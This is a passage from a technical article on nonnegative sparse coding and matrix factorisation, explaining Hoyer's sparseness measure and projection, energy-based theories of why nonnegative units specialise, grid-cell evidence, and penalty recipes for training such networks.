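with D and Z nonnegative and every feature of length 1. For fixed features, Lee and Seung's update needs only one extra term:

$$z_k\leftarrow z_k\,\frac{(D^\top x)_k}{(D^\top Dz)_k+\lambda}.$$

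The λ in the denominator makes every amount smaller. With a single feature, the best amount is the feature's overlap with the image minus λ, or zero if the result is negative. To learn the features, the algorithm takes a small gradient step, sets any negative entries to zero and rescales each feature to length 1.

*Inference via Sparse Coding in a Hierarchical Vision Model* (2021) points out that this differs from learning a signed sparse code and then setting its negative coefficients to zero. The nonnegativity constraint also changes which features the method learns, because the features have to combine without subtraction.

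Hoyer tested nonnegative sparse coding on images of 3 by 3 pixels made from ten known features: the six single horizontal and vertical bars, and four double bars, each two pixels wide. Set to learn ten features, it recovered all ten. NMF found the six single bars when set to learn six features, but not all of them when set to learn ten.

NMF gains nothing from a separate double-bar feature, because two single bars reproduce a double bar exactly. The sparsity penalty favours the double-bar feature because it can draw a double bar of brightness 1 with an amount of 2.45, whereas two single-bar features need 1.73 each, or 3.46 in total. The penalty would also favour a double-bar feature if two independent bars just happened to appear together often. A sparsity penalty can therefore turn a common combination into its own feature when the dictionary has more features than it needs.

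### Measuring sparseness

The drawback of λ is that its value doesn't tell the user how sparse the result will be, so finding the right one takes trial and error. Hoyer's 2004 method lets the user set the sparseness directly. It measures the sparseness of a vector x with n entries as

$$\frac{\sqrt n-\sum_i|x_i|\Big/\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}}{\sqrt n-1}.$$

The measure is 0 when all entries have the same size and 1 when only one is nonzero. With four entries, it is 2 minus the ratio of their sum to the vector's Euclidean length.

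| Vector | Sum | Length | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| (2, 2, 1, 1) | 6 | 3.16 | 0.10 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.59 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A sparseness level is easier to picture as a number of pixels. In a face image of 19 by 19 pixels, a feature with sparseness 0.8 could be about 21 equally bright pixels on a black background. With sparseness 0.2, it could be about 237 of the 361 pixels.

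Doubling every entry leaves the measure unchanged, so an algorithm can't improve its score by shrinking everything. For this reason, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the measure as a penalty when training autoencoders on language-model activations.

But the measure doesn't count zeros. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026), which uses it to compare NMF fits, notes that it arguably measures skewness rather than sparsity. *An Integrated Framework for Assessing Interpretability in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (2026) criticises it as too sensitive to small, noisy entries and proposes a generalisation with adjustable exponents. Small entries can have a large effect. A 361-pixel feature with one pixel at 1 and the rest at 0 has a sparseness of 1, but raising the other pixels to 0.02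 lowers it to 0.63.

### Enforcing a chosen level

The user can fix the sparseness of the features, the codes or both. For the codes, the constraint applies to each row of Z, which lists how much of one feature goes into each image. High sparseness then means each feature is strong in only a few images. This makes the codes sparse on average, but a particular image may still use many features.

For a matrix without a sparseness constraint, the algorithm uses Lee and Seung's multiplicative updates. For a constrained matrix, it takes a gradient step and then applies a *projection*, which replaces each feature (or row of codes) with the nearest nonnegative vector that has the required sparseness. The projection keeps a feature's length unchanged and gives every row of codes length 1. With the length fixed, setting the sparseness is the same as setting the sum of the vector's entries.

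Suppose a gradient step has produced the feature (4, 2, 2, 1), with length 5, sum 9 and sparseness 0.2. For a sparseness of 0.6, the sum has to be 7. The projection works as follows:

1. Subtract 0.5 from every entry, giving (3.5, 1.5, 1.5, 0.5). The sum is now 7, but the length has fallen to 4.12.
2. Move directly away from the vector with four equal entries, (1.75, 1.75, 1.75, 1.75), until the length is 5 again. This gives (4.62, 1.34, 1.34, −0.30).
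3. Set the negative entry to zero and keep it there. Repeat the first two steps on the other three entries, giving (4.74, 1.13, 1.13, 0).

If more entries had become negative, the algorithm would have fixed those at zero too and run another round. In principle, this could take as many rounds as there are entries. Hoyer had no better theoretical bound, but in tests with up to 10,000 entries, the projection never needed more than ten rounds.

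### Sparse features or sparse codes?

Hoyer illustrates sparse codes with the example of a doctor looking for patterns in patients' symptoms. Most diseases are rare, so each should appear in few patients, but a disease can cause many symptoms. The codes should therefore be sparse, but the features need not be. For parts of objects in images, it may make sense for both to be sparse, since a part appears in few images and covers few pixels.

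On the CBCL faces, constraining the features and constraining the codes have opposite effects. When Hoyer set the sparseness of the features to 0.8, slightly above the average that NMF reaches by itself, the features were local, much like NMF's. When he set the sparseness of the codes to 0.8 and left the features unconstrained, the features were whole faces, similar to those from vector quantisation, because each face could use only a few features and each feature had to describe more of it.

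Setting the sparseness of the features to 0.2 also gave features that were not local. Hoyer's method fixes sparseness at an exact level, so it can make features less sparse than NMF would, which a sparseness penalty cannot do.

On ORL, raising the sparseness of the features from 0.5 to 0.6 and then to 0.75 changed them from whole faces to parts. Hoyer found that the exact level didn't matter much.

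All this evidence comes from looking at pictures of features. In *Learning Image Components for Object Recognition*, Spratling (2006) objected that nobody had tested NMF's parts rigorously, and counted how many known parts each method recovered. The images were 8 by 8 pixels, and each of the 16 possible horizontal and vertical bars appeared with probability 1/8. Every method could learn 32 features, and Spratling averaged the results over 25 trials.

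With 100 training images, most versions of NMF did poorly. Many learned the same bar several times, or bars with missing pixels. Hoyer's 2004 method found 15.7 bars on average when the sparseness of the features was set to 0.5, and all 16 when the sparseness of the codes was also set to 0.7. With 400 images, it found every bar in every trial under both settings, as did nonnegative sparse coding. When Spratling reduced the dictionary to 16 features, only Hoyer's method with sparse features still reliably found nearly all the bars, with or without the constraint on the codes.

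A network whose units compete by blocking one another's inputs did about as well, finding 15.9 bars from 100 images without an explicit sparseness constraint. Spratling also found that NMF needs sparseness constraints to handle parts that hide one another, but that the constraints make it miss parts under some conditions.

### Choosing the level

Rough knowledge of the parts can suggest a starting value. In Spratling's images, a bar covers 8 of 64 pixels, so its sparseness is 0.74. If a bar appears in one image out of eight, its row of codes over 100 images has a sparseness of about 0.72, close to the 0.7 that Spratling used. Spratling's value for the features was 0.5, lower than a clean bar's 0.74, so those features had to contain some light outside the bar. If that light were spread evenly, the background would be about 9 per cent as bright as the bar. Such a feature would still pass Spratling's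 test for recognising a bar.

Features that are not sparse enough look like whole objects or have a faint haze over the entire image, and features that are too sparse break up into fragments. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues found that 196 NMF features learned from handwritten digits were so local that they were hard to recognise as strokes. Codes that are too sparse produce whole-object prototypes. Forcing features or codes to a sparsity level that doesn't suit the data usually raises the reconstruction error, so plotting the error against the sparsity level is useful.

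When sparsity is set by a penalty rather than fixed at a chosen level, too large a λ switches features off altogether. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization in the Component-Wise L1 Norm for Sparse Data* (2026), which studies NMF with absolute errors, found that small deviations from a good penalty setting made little difference, and describes trial and error as a reasonable way to choose it. It also reports that some starting points lead to overly sparse factors, so if the dictionary is unexpectedly empty, it may be worth restarting from a different point before changing the penalty.

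Hoyer's method gives every feature the same sparseness, which doesn't suit data whose real parts differ in size. *BioBlobs* (2025), a deep network that divides proteins into functional parts, uses a related measure as a penalty so that parts can vary in size. It looks for parts of 3 to about 30 amino acids.

### Splitting signed data into two channels

Nonnegative methods can't reproduce the negative values in a filtered photograph. Hoyer's solution, introduced in *Modeling Receptive Fields with Non-Negative Sparse Coding* (2003), is to split each pixel into two numbers. An ON channel holds the positive values and an OFF channel holds the sizes of the negative ones, much as the retina signals light and dark separately. The patch (2, −1, 0, −3) becomes

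(2, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 3).

Subtracting the second half from the first recovers the patch, and doing the same to a learned feature shows what it looks like.

Splitting doubles the length of every image and feature, and it can also double the number of features needed. For example, the patches (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are the same edge with light and dark swapped, so a signed code describes both with one feature. After splitting, they become (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which share no nonzero entries, so a nonnegative code needs two features.

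Splitting the data into ON and OFF channels also isn't equivalent to semi-NMF, whose signed features can cancel one another in the reconstruction. If one feature adds to a pixel's ON channel and another adds the same amount to its OFF channel, the two amounts cancel when we subtract the channels, but the algorithm counts both as errors.

On patches prepared this way, plain NMF learned round blobs. When Hoyer set the sparseness of the codes to 0.85 and left the sparseness of the features unconstrained, the method learned oriented edges like those from signed sparse coding. The same constraint that produced whole-face prototypes from face images therefore produced localised features from patches. Local NMF didn't produce oriented features from these data.

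*Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* also obtained localised features from signed sparse dictionary learning but not from NMF when each method learned 64 features from 100,000 natural image patches.

### Four combinations on the ORL faces

All four combinations of constraints can be compared on the ORL faces, although no single experiment covers them all. With neither constraint, scikit-learn's *Faces dataset decompositions* applies PCA to the same 400 faces, under the name Olivetti, and the resulting "eigenfaces" cover the whole face. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues compared NMF with three autoencoders, and the table shows the errors they measured on 100 test faces using 300 features.

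| Constraint | Method | Features | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | PCA | Whole faces | not reported |
| Nonnegative only | NMF | Mostly whole faces | 7.57 |
| Sparse only | Sparse autoencoder | Blends of whole faces | 8.64 |
| Both | Hoyer's NMF with sparse features | Parts at the higher levels | not reported |
| Both | Autoencoder that penalises negative weights | Parts | 5.49 |
| Both | Autoencoder that forbids negative weights | Mostly whole faces | 15.74 |

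Only methods with both constraints produced parts, but not all of them did. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues attribute the failure in the last row to the strict ban on negative weights, which their method replaces with a penalty. The two autoencoders also differ in other ways, such as whether the encoder and decoder share weights, so the comparison doesn't establish that the ban caused the failure. In their method, increasing the penalty on negative weights did make the features sparser and the parts smaller.

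The errors are weak evidence about the constraints. With as many features as training faces, NMF could copy every training face into its dictionary. The "sparse only" autoencoder is also partly nonnegative, because its weights can be negative but its activations are always between 0 and 1.

A cleaner comparison would use one algorithm and change one constraint at a time. The dictionary learner in scikit-learn allows this because it has separate options for nonnegative features and nonnegative codes, and an adjustable sparsity penalty. Its example with face images first subtracts the average face, which makes some pixels negative. A dictionary and code that are both nonnegative cannot reproduce those pixels, so using both constraints together requires the original images or images split into positive and negative channels.

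## Why nonnegative, low-energy units come to specialise

Like a sparsity penalty, a penalty on *activity energy* works together with nonnegative codes. Activity energy is the average squared activation of each unit, summed over the layer. Penalising it can single out one set of units when codes must be nonnegative, but does little to narrow the choice of units when codes can have either sign, as the four-pixel example showed.

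Nonnegative, low-energy units often have a simple meaning. A *factor* is any quantity that varies from one input to the next, such as an object's size or an animal's position. A *specialised unit* responds to one factor, while a *mixed unit* responds to several. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) asked why the brain contains both kinds of neuron. They proposed a mechanism that applies to any layer whose activations cannot be negative.

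### The cost of a baseline

Let a and b be independent factors, each uniform between −1 and 1. A unit that responds to them linearly has the activation

$$z=w_1a+w_2b+c.$$

The constant c is the unit's *baseline*. It must be large enough to keep z at or above zero for every input, and any excess wastes energy. Both factors average zero, so c is also the unit's average activation, and the unit's energy is the variance of z plus c².

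Without a baseline, a unit with weights of 0.8 on a and −0.6 on b would have an activation of −1.4 when a = −1 and b = 1, so it needs a baseline of 1.4. Its variance is 0.33, so its energy is 0.33 + 1.4² = 2.29. A unit with a weight of 1 on a alone has the same variance but needs a baseline of only 1, so its energy is 1.33.

The layer also has to keep the information about both factors. The mixed unit can do this together with a second unit, 0.6a + 0.8b. This mixed pair is a rotation of the specialised pair, so both pairs have the same total variance, and a linear read-out of a and b needs weights with the same sum of squares. Only the baselines differ, and they raise the energy from 2.67 for the specialised pair to 4.59 for the mixed pair.

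Signed units need no baseline, so without the nonnegativity constraint both pairs would have an energy of 0.67. A sparsity penalty on signed codes would even favour mixing, because the average absolute values add up to 0.94 for (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, but to 1 for a and b. Uniform factors are not sparse, so the sparsest directions are not the factors. Whittington and colleagues also found no specialised units when they trained linear networks with sparsity penalties of various strengths.

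### Independent factors

Whittington and colleagues' first theorem covers any number of independent factors with mean zero, the same variance σ² and the same range, from −r to r. The layer computes z = Ms + c, where s lists the factors and row j of M holds the weights of unit j. That unit needs a baseline of r times the sum of its absolute weights. Squaring this sum produces cross terms, and the energy of the whole layer is

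$$\Big(1+\frac{r^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)C+r^2\sum_j\sum_{k\neq l}|M_{jk}||M_{jl}|,$$

where C is the layer's total variance. If C is fixed, only the cross terms can change, and they vanish only when no unit has two nonzero weights. For the unit with weights 0.8 and −0.6, the first term is 1.33 and the cross terms add 0.96.

Fixing the variance keeps the layer from falling silent, but it doesn't force the layer to represent every factor. A layer that encodes one factor and ignores the rest also reaches the minimum. The second theorem therefore requires the layer to reconstruct the data, and assumes the following:

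1. The data are x = Ds. The factors are as before, and the features in D have equal lengths and lie at right angles to one another.
2. The activations are a linear function of the factors plus baselines, and none is negative.
3. A linear read-out reconstructs x exactly, and its squared weights add up to a fixed number.

Every layer with the lowest possible energy then has no mixed units and at least one unit for each factor. This holds even though the layer receives only x, in which the factors are already combined. Requiring the features to be at right angles is a strong condition, but random features approximately meet it when there are many measurements and few factors.

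The theorem doesn't limit how many units can represent the same factor. Four copies of a unit, each with half the activation and half the read-out weight, together use exactly as much energy as the original. Counting units can therefore overestimate the number of factors a layer represents.

Categories need a separate theorem because they are mutually exclusive (a cat is not also a dog). Whittington and colleagues prove that if the categories are equally likely and their features again have equal lengths and lie at right angles, the nonnegative layer that uses the least energy has no unit that responds to two categories. Nonnegative patterns of activity are at right angles only if they share no active unit, and patterns that are closer together need larger read-out weights to tell them apart. In their simulations of this case, a sparsity penalty also produced specialised units.

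### Range rather than independence

Now suppose the pair (a, b) is uniform over the diamond |a| + |b| ≤ 1, so a and b cannot both be extreme. A specialised unit still needs a baseline of 1, because each factor can reach −1. But a + b never falls below −1, so the unit (a + b)/√2 needs a baseline of only 0.71. Its energy is 0.67, compared with 1.17 for a specialised unit. The table gives the energy of three pairs of units.

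| Two units | Data fill the square | Data fill the diamond |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| 0.8a − 0.6b and 0.6a + 0.8b | 4.59 | 1.61 |
| (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 | 4.67 | 1.33 |

Correlation can't explain the reversal, because a and b are uncorrelated in both the square and the diamond, but independence still could. The diamond is a square turned by 45 degrees, so in the diamond (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are independent, while a and b are not.

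To separate the effect of independence from that of range, let a and b each be −1 or 1 and agree 90 per cent of the time. They are strongly dependent, with a correlation of 0.8, but all four combinations occur. The specialised pair has an energy of 4 and the diagonal pair has an energy of 6. Mixing takes more energy despite the dependence, because a unit's baseline has to offset its most negative value, however rarely that value occurs.

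Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, turned this into an exact condition for any finite dataset. The layer must reconstruct the factors linearly and without error, have more units than there are factors, and minimise its activity energy plus λ times its squared input and output weights. First subtract each factor's average and, if necessary, flip its sign so that it extends no further below zero than above. For two factors, the cheapest layer is then fully specialised if and only if every pair of nonzero weights satisfies

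$$\big(\min[w_1a+w_2b]\big)^2+2w_1w_2\,\mathrm{cov}(a,b)\;>\;w_1^2(\min a)^2+w_2^2(\min b)^2.$$

The left side is the energy of a mixed unit, and the right side is the energy of the two specialised units that replace it, with the terms common to both sides removed. The constant λ doesn't appear. Specialised units already have the smallest weights possible for a given strength of encoding, so specialising never increases the weight penalty.

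The condition can also be stated geometrically, using a matrix F with the squared minima on its diagonal and the negated covariances elsewhere. The lowest-energy layer is specialised exactly when the *convex hull* of the data, the smallest convex region that contains every data point, encloses the ellipse yᵀF⁻¹y = 1. For some datasets F gives an unbounded curve instead of an ellipse, and a mixed layer always uses less energy. This resembles sufficient scattering in NMF, where the codes have to surround a circle.

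For uncorrelated factors that range from −1 to 1, the ellipse is the unit circle, which fits inside the square but not inside the diamond. If we cut equal corners off the square and spread the data evenly over what is left, specialised units use the least energy until the square becomes a regular octagon, which removes 17 per cent of its area. Any deeper cut crosses the circle, and some mixing then uses less energy.

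Correlation tilts and stretches the ellipse. In the example with four combinations, the ellipse is long and thin and points towards the two rare ones, so the rare cases keep the units specialised. The unit (a − b)/√2 has an energy of 2.2, only slightly more than the 2 that specialised units would have in its place.

Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which removing a single point changes the optimum from specialised to mixed. Across many generated datasets, their condition predicted which optimal layers were specialised, whereas a measure of statistical dependence did not. But that sensitivity to single points depends on exact reconstruction. In another test, the data were the four corners of a square, one of which had a probability of only 1 per cent. The units specialised when reconstruction errors were penalised heavily, but with a lighter penalty the optimum had some error and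 mixed the factors. For real data, it is therefore safer to ask whether the extreme combinations occur reasonably often than whether they occur at all.

Specialised units use less energy than mixed ones if every factor can reach its lowest value while any other factor is at either of its extremes. This simpler rule is sufficient but not necessary. It extends to factors with several dimensions, such as position on a map, where a group of units specialises in each factor. It also holds if the cost raises activations to any power above 1 instead of squaring them. For the plain sum of activations, which is closer to Barlow's count of impulses, the proof shows only that replacing a mixed unit with specialised ones doesn't increase the activity cost.

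### Features that overlap

Both papers assume that the factors reach the layer along perpendicular features. Two lamps that light the same wall don't meet this assumption, because their patterns of light overlap in some pixels. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell and colleagues allow any linearly independent features. Their model is a linear autoencoder with a nonnegative hidden layer, and its loss again includes the energy and λ times the squared weights.

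When features overlap, the two energy penalties conflict. Large baselines still penalise mixing, but the weights can now be smaller if units combine factors whose features overlap. The theorem shows that the lowest-energy autoencoder recovers the factors if and only if they are *tightly scattered*, meaning that the convex hull of their values encloses an ellipse and touches it only in the directions of the axes. The factors' lowest values still set the ellipse's height and width, but its tilt now depends on the overlap and on λ as well as on the covariance.

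Consider two independent factors, uniform between −1 and 1, whose features have length 1 and overlap by g (the cosine of the angle between them, here positive). Working through the theorem's formula gives the condition

$$g\left(\frac43+\frac{2\lambda}{1-g^2}\right)<1.$$

Specialised units are optimal for any overlap below 0.75 when λ is close to zero, but only below about 0.28 when λ is 1. So even independent factors that fill the whole square can end up mixed if their features overlap and the weight penalty is high. Overlap can also favour specialisation, by tilting the ellipse away from a corner where there are no data.

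Like NMF, the problem is not convex in the activations Z, because swapping two units gives a second solution with the same objective value. Dorrell and colleagues therefore optimise over the matrix Q = ZᵀZ, which holds the inner product of the activations for every pair of inputs and does not change when units are swapped. The activity energy is the sum of Q's diagonal divided by the number of inputs, and the weight penalties and the nonnegativity constraint are also convex in Q. Any local optimum is then a global one, so the proof only has to check small changes to the specialised solution.

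### Pairs of opposed units

All these theorems assume that activations are a linear function of the factors. Whittington and colleagues left this assumption out of the published version of their second theorem, and in the current version they credit Jacob Zavatone-Veth with spotting the error. The published theorem also required only that the read-out weights be finite. Under that condition the energy has no minimum, because one can keep lowering it by scaling the activations down and the weights up.

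The corrected paper gives a counterexample to the theorem without linearity. Let u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2, with a and b independent and uniform as before, and use four units:

max(u, 0), max(−u, 0), max(v, 0), max(−v, 0).

Subtracting the second activation from the first gives u, and subtracting the fourth from the third gives v, so a linear read-out recovers both factors. Every unit is mixed, but none needs a baseline, because each is inactive while its partner is active. The layer's energy is 0.67. The best linear layer with the same total of squared read-out weights has an energy of 1.33, and Whittington and colleagues prove that no nonnegative layer with that total can have an energy below 0.67.

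The same construction works for specialised units. Replacing u and v with a and b gives four specialised units whose energy is also 0.67, with the same read-out weights. Mixed and specialised units therefore have the same energy, and the ambiguity under rotation returns. ReLU units can form such pairs, so the theorem doesn't guarantee specialised units in a ReLU layer, although units in the nonlinear networks that Whittington and colleagues trained often specialised anyway.

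An opposed pair isn't always cheaper than a single unit. Dorrell and colleagues worked out when it is for one variable I, which nonnegative units may encode in any nonlinear way as long as a linear read-out recovers it. The optimum takes one of two forms. Either all active units rise and fall together with the variable, or some respond only above a threshold (ON units) and the others only below it (OFF units). If the lowest value of I is 0 and rising units are the cheaper kind of single channel, one channel is best when

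$$P(I=0)>\frac{(\text{mean of }I)^2}{\text{mean of }I^2}.$$

For a variable spread evenly between 0 and 1, the right side is 0.75 and the left side is 0, so splitting is more efficient. Placing the threshold at 0.5 lowers the combined energy of activity and weights by 29 per cent. If the variable is instead exactly 0 in more than 43 per cent of cases and uniform otherwise, a single channel is best, because a single rising unit is silent whenever the variable is 0, whereas an OFF unit would have to be active.

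Dorrell and colleagues call such a variable sparse, and use the result to explain why the retina splits its dense signals into ON and OFF cells while sparse codes in the cortex use single channels. They checked the threshold against simulations, not recordings. Sparsity here depends on how often the variable is at its lowest value, rather than at zero. Suppose a signed variable is 0 in 90 per cent of cases and −1 or 1 in 5 per cent each. It is sparse in the usual sense, but its lowest value is −1, so a single unit would need a baseline to represent 0. Measured from −1, the threshold is 91 per cent, but the probability of the lowest value is only 5 per cent, so splitting uses much less energy. The amounts of edge features in signed sparse coding are distributed in this way, with a peak at zero and tails on both sides.

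### Grid cells, objects and rewards

The main biological evidence comes from the entorhinal cortex, a region involved in navigation. *Grid cells* there fire when an animal is at any of many places that form a hexagonal lattice. *Object-vector cells* fire when the animal is at a particular distance and direction from an object. If objects can be anywhere, the animal's position and its position relative to objects can vary separately, so the theory predicts separate populations of cells for the two, which recordings confirm.

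Whittington and colleagues trained a model on simulated worlds of 16 by 16 locations, with up to eight randomly placed objects. At every location, the units had to predict the location itself, whether an object was there and the best move towards the nearest object. The activity at each location also had to follow from the activity at the previous location and the move between them, as it would in an animal that tracks its position from its own movements. With ReLU units, one group formed that resembled grid cells and stayed the same when objects moved, and another that resembled object-vector cells and followed the objects. Without the ReLU, all the units looked alike, with several irregular peaks of activity.

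This comparison supports the account of why the groups separate, but it doesn't explain the hexagons, as Whittington and colleagues acknowledge. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of theories of grid cells, points out that natural versions of efficient coding do not produce grids. With unlimited neurons, one version produces *place cells*, which each fire in a single location. The review treats tracking one's own movement as the key computation missing from these theories. Whittington and colleagues' model includes it through a separate constraint.

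Grid cells also come in groups called modules, each with its own lattice, and the theory offers an explanation for this too. Dorrell and colleagues treat the lattices as sums of waves and ask when one unit should combine two frequencies. For example, cos 2t is at 1 whenever cos t is at −1, so their sum never falls below −1.125. A unit that adds them has an energy of 2.27, compared with a total energy of 3 for two separate units. If the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, the sum comes arbitrarily close to −2 and the mixed unit has an energy of 5. They prove that frequencies should mix when one is a whole multiple of the other and separate when their ratio is irrational. For other ratios, such as 3 to 2, their simulations and a proof in limited cases also favour separation.

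The 2026 paper by Dorrell and colleagues reaches a similar conclusion from the cells' activity alone. If the joint activity of a population is spread widely enough, any rotation that keeps every activation nonnegative only reorders the cells. Idealised grid cells from two modules meet this condition unless one lattice frequency is close to a whole-number multiple of the other. The result assumes the lattices and explains only why cells with them stay separate.

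The most specific test concerns how rewards affect grid cells, on which two recording studies from 2019 seemed to conflict. Boccara and colleagues found that the cells' firing fields shifted towards rewarded places, so the cells carried information about both space and reward. Butler and colleagues found that rewards rotated the grid, but the cells still carried information only about space. Whittington and colleagues attributed the difference to whether space and reward were independent, because in their model the fields shifted only when objects always stayed in the same places.

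That explanation doesn't fully account for the results, because reward and position were dependent in both experiments. The 2024 paper by Dorrell and colleagues instead explains the difference by range, meaning which combinations of position and reward location could occur. Butler and colleagues alternated between rewards at specific places and rewards scattered at random, so every combination could occur. Boccara and colleagues kept the possible reward locations fixed for a whole day, which ruled many combinations out. Dorrell and colleagues then trained linear recurrent networks, which update their activity at each step, to report their position and their displacement from a reward. They varied the share of rooms in which the reward was in one of two fixed places. The units stayed specialised until that share reached 100 per cent, and then became mixed.

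I find this explanation persuasive, but it is only modest evidence for the theory. The theory came after the recordings, the explanation changed once to fit them, and the two experiments came from different laboratories, so they may differ in many ways besides where the rewards were placed. The networks show what an efficient linear system would do under similar conditions, but nobody has yet varied only the range of combinations in real animals. The theory predicts that, in such an experiment, adding a few sessions with random rewards should keep grid cells purely spatial, even if most sessions use fixed rewards. Very rare random sessions might not be enough, given what happened to the rare corner above.

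Other influences could separate neurons by function. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) accepts the account based on nonnegativity and energy, but adds that long connections use a lot of resources and that genes appear to constrain some of the brain's modularity. It also notes that baseline firing may protect neurons by preventing a build-up of ions. If neurons have to maintain baseline firing anyway, moderate mixing might use no extra energy.

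The theory predicts mixed neurons when the data lack extreme combinations, so finding them is not necessarily evidence against it. Apparent mixing can also be an artefact of the analysis. Dorrell and colleagues simulated an agent that tracks three objects whose positions are correlated, and each unit in the network encoded only one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would have classified the units for the third as mixed. *INTENSE* (2026), a method for analysing recordings of neurons during behaviour, attributed about 40 per cent of apparent mixed selectivity in the hippocampus to correlations among the behavioural variables. The remainder is consistent with real mixing.

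This flexibility makes the theory hard to refute with recordings alone, because either kind of neuron can fit it unless the experimenter knows which combinations of factors the animal has encountered.

### Nonlinearity, noise, width and search

The theorems also assume that the layer's only task is to make the factors available to a linear read-out. If a later stage has to compute a nonlinear function of the factors, such as whether exactly one of two conditions holds, mixed units can be useful, because nonlinear mixtures let a linear read-out compute some functions that it could not compute from the separate factors. Whittington and colleagues give as a likely example the fruit fly's mushroom body, where cells combine their inputs almost at random.

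Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, extend the result to nonlinear encoders trained to classify, but getting one unit per factor requires exactly as many units as factors. They find that with fewer units than factors, the best encoder is generally nonlinear. The theorems in the other three papers that require exact reconstruction don't cover that case, because a layer with fewer units than independent factors cannot reconstruct them all linearly. None of those three papers includes noise in the activations, which Dorrell and colleagues list among the effects still to study.

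According to *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026), a network can keep its computations in separate subspaces of its activity even when every unit is mixed. Rotating the activity of such a layer would give it specialised units, so counting mixed units can make a network look less organised than it is.

The theorems describe the layer with the lowest energy, which training may not find. Convexity doesn't guarantee an efficient way to find it, because an algorithm would have to check whether a matrix Q can come from nonnegative activations, which is NP-hard. The general convexity result also requires at least as many units as data points. Dorrell and colleagues' theorem on recovering factors avoids this requirement because the specialised solution uses few units, so it remains optimal in a narrower layer.

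The conditions are also difficult to check on real data, because the ellipse depends on the true factors, which the analyst usually doesn't know. The test that Dorrell and colleagues applied to grid cells needs only the activations, so one can try it on a trained layer, although such checks are often NP-hard too. If the layer passes, no rotation of its activations gives a different set of nonnegative units, but the units don't necessarily each stand for a single factor.

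## Training deep networks under these constraints

The theorems about specialised units cover only linear codes with the lowest possible energy, and a trained deep network's code may be neither linear nor lowest in energy. The only way to find out whether the constraints still produce specialised units in deep networks is to train such networks and look at the units. Most networks that researchers have trained for this purpose are small, and their data are usually generated from known factors.

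### The recipe

Whittington and colleagues add three penalties to the loss for the task:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\beta_n\sum_i\max(-a_i,0)+\beta_a\sum_l\lVert a_l\rVert^2+\beta_w\sum_l\lVert W_l\rVert^2,$$

where a lists activations, W lists weights and l numbers the layers. The task loss is the error of the network's predictions or reconstructions, and it keeps the layers from falling silent.

The first penalty applies only to negative activations, so a network of ReLU units doesn't need it. Without nonnegativity, rotated mixtures of the factors have the same activity energy as the factors themselves. The second penalty discourages large baselines, which a mixed unit could otherwise have without being penalized.

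The third penalty is ordinary weight decay, and it stops the network from escaping the second by scaling its activations down and its weights up. With both penalties, multiplying the activations by s and dividing the read-out weights by s gives a total of

$$s^2\beta_aE+\frac{\beta_wR}{s^2},$$

where E is the energy and R is the sum of the squared read-out weights. At the best s this equals 2√(β_aβ_wER), which still grows with E. The mixed pair of units from the previous section, with an energy of 4.59 against 2.67 for the specialised pair, would have a total penalty 31 per cent higher.

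Whittington and colleagues tested the three constraints on linear networks with one hidden layer. The units specialised when all three were applied and remained mixed when any one was removed.

The table lists the penalty strengths in four of the experiments described below.

| Experiment | Negative activity | Activity energy | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whittington and colleagues, predicting from six factors | 2.0 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
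| Whittington and colleagues, autoencoders for six factors | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Dorrell and colleagues, what-where task | ReLU | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Dorrell and colleagues, autoencoder for three factors | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

These values are only starting points, because the right strength depends on the scale of the task loss and on whether the implementation sums or averages over units. Where there is a penalty on negative activity, it is at least 100 times as strong as the energy penalty, so it acts almost as a hard constraint.

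### Six factors and five hidden layers

In the main experiment, Whittington and colleagues used six independent factors, each uniform between 0 and 1. They rotated these into six inputs, each a mixture of all the factors, and trained networks to predict six other random mixtures of the factors.

They scored specialisation with the *mutual information ratio*. Mutual information measures how much knowing a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about a factor. For each active unit, the method divides the largest of its mutual information values for the six factors by their sum, then averages over units and rescales so that 0 means no preference and 1 means perfect specialisation. The score is strict, so a unit with 1.5 bits about one factor and 0.1 bits about each of the other five would score only 0.70. The more common *mutual information gap* is high only when a single unit represents each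 factor, so harmless duplicates lower it.

In a network with five hidden layers of 180 to 188 ReLU units, every layer specialised. When Whittington and colleagues cubed each input and kept the targets the same, the early layers contained mixed units, while the later layers still specialised.

The last hidden layer is the easiest to explain because a linear read-out connects it to targets that are linear in the factors, much as the theorem assumes. The early layers have to undo the cubing first. Whittington and colleagues conjecture that the constraints push every layer to be as linear in the factors, and as specialised, as its computation allows. If so, the presence of mixed units early in a network is weak evidence of whether the constraints are working, and it is better to examine a layer from which the factors can already be read linearly.

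The autoencoders had ten code units and were trained on 50-dimensional data, generated from six factors either linearly or by a random network with one hidden layer. In both cases the units specialised only when all the constraints were applied. The autoencoders were not given the number of factors, but their codes needed at least six units to separate the factors.

For images, Whittington and colleagues used Shapes3D, a dataset of simple rendered scenes that vary in six factors. They trained a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), whose encoder outputs the mean and spread of a distribution for each unit instead of a single activation. The decoder receives a random sample from each distribution, and a penalty keeps the distributions close to a standard Gaussian. This penalty includes the square of the mean, so it already penalizes activity, and they only had to add weight decay and constrain the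 means to be nonnegative.

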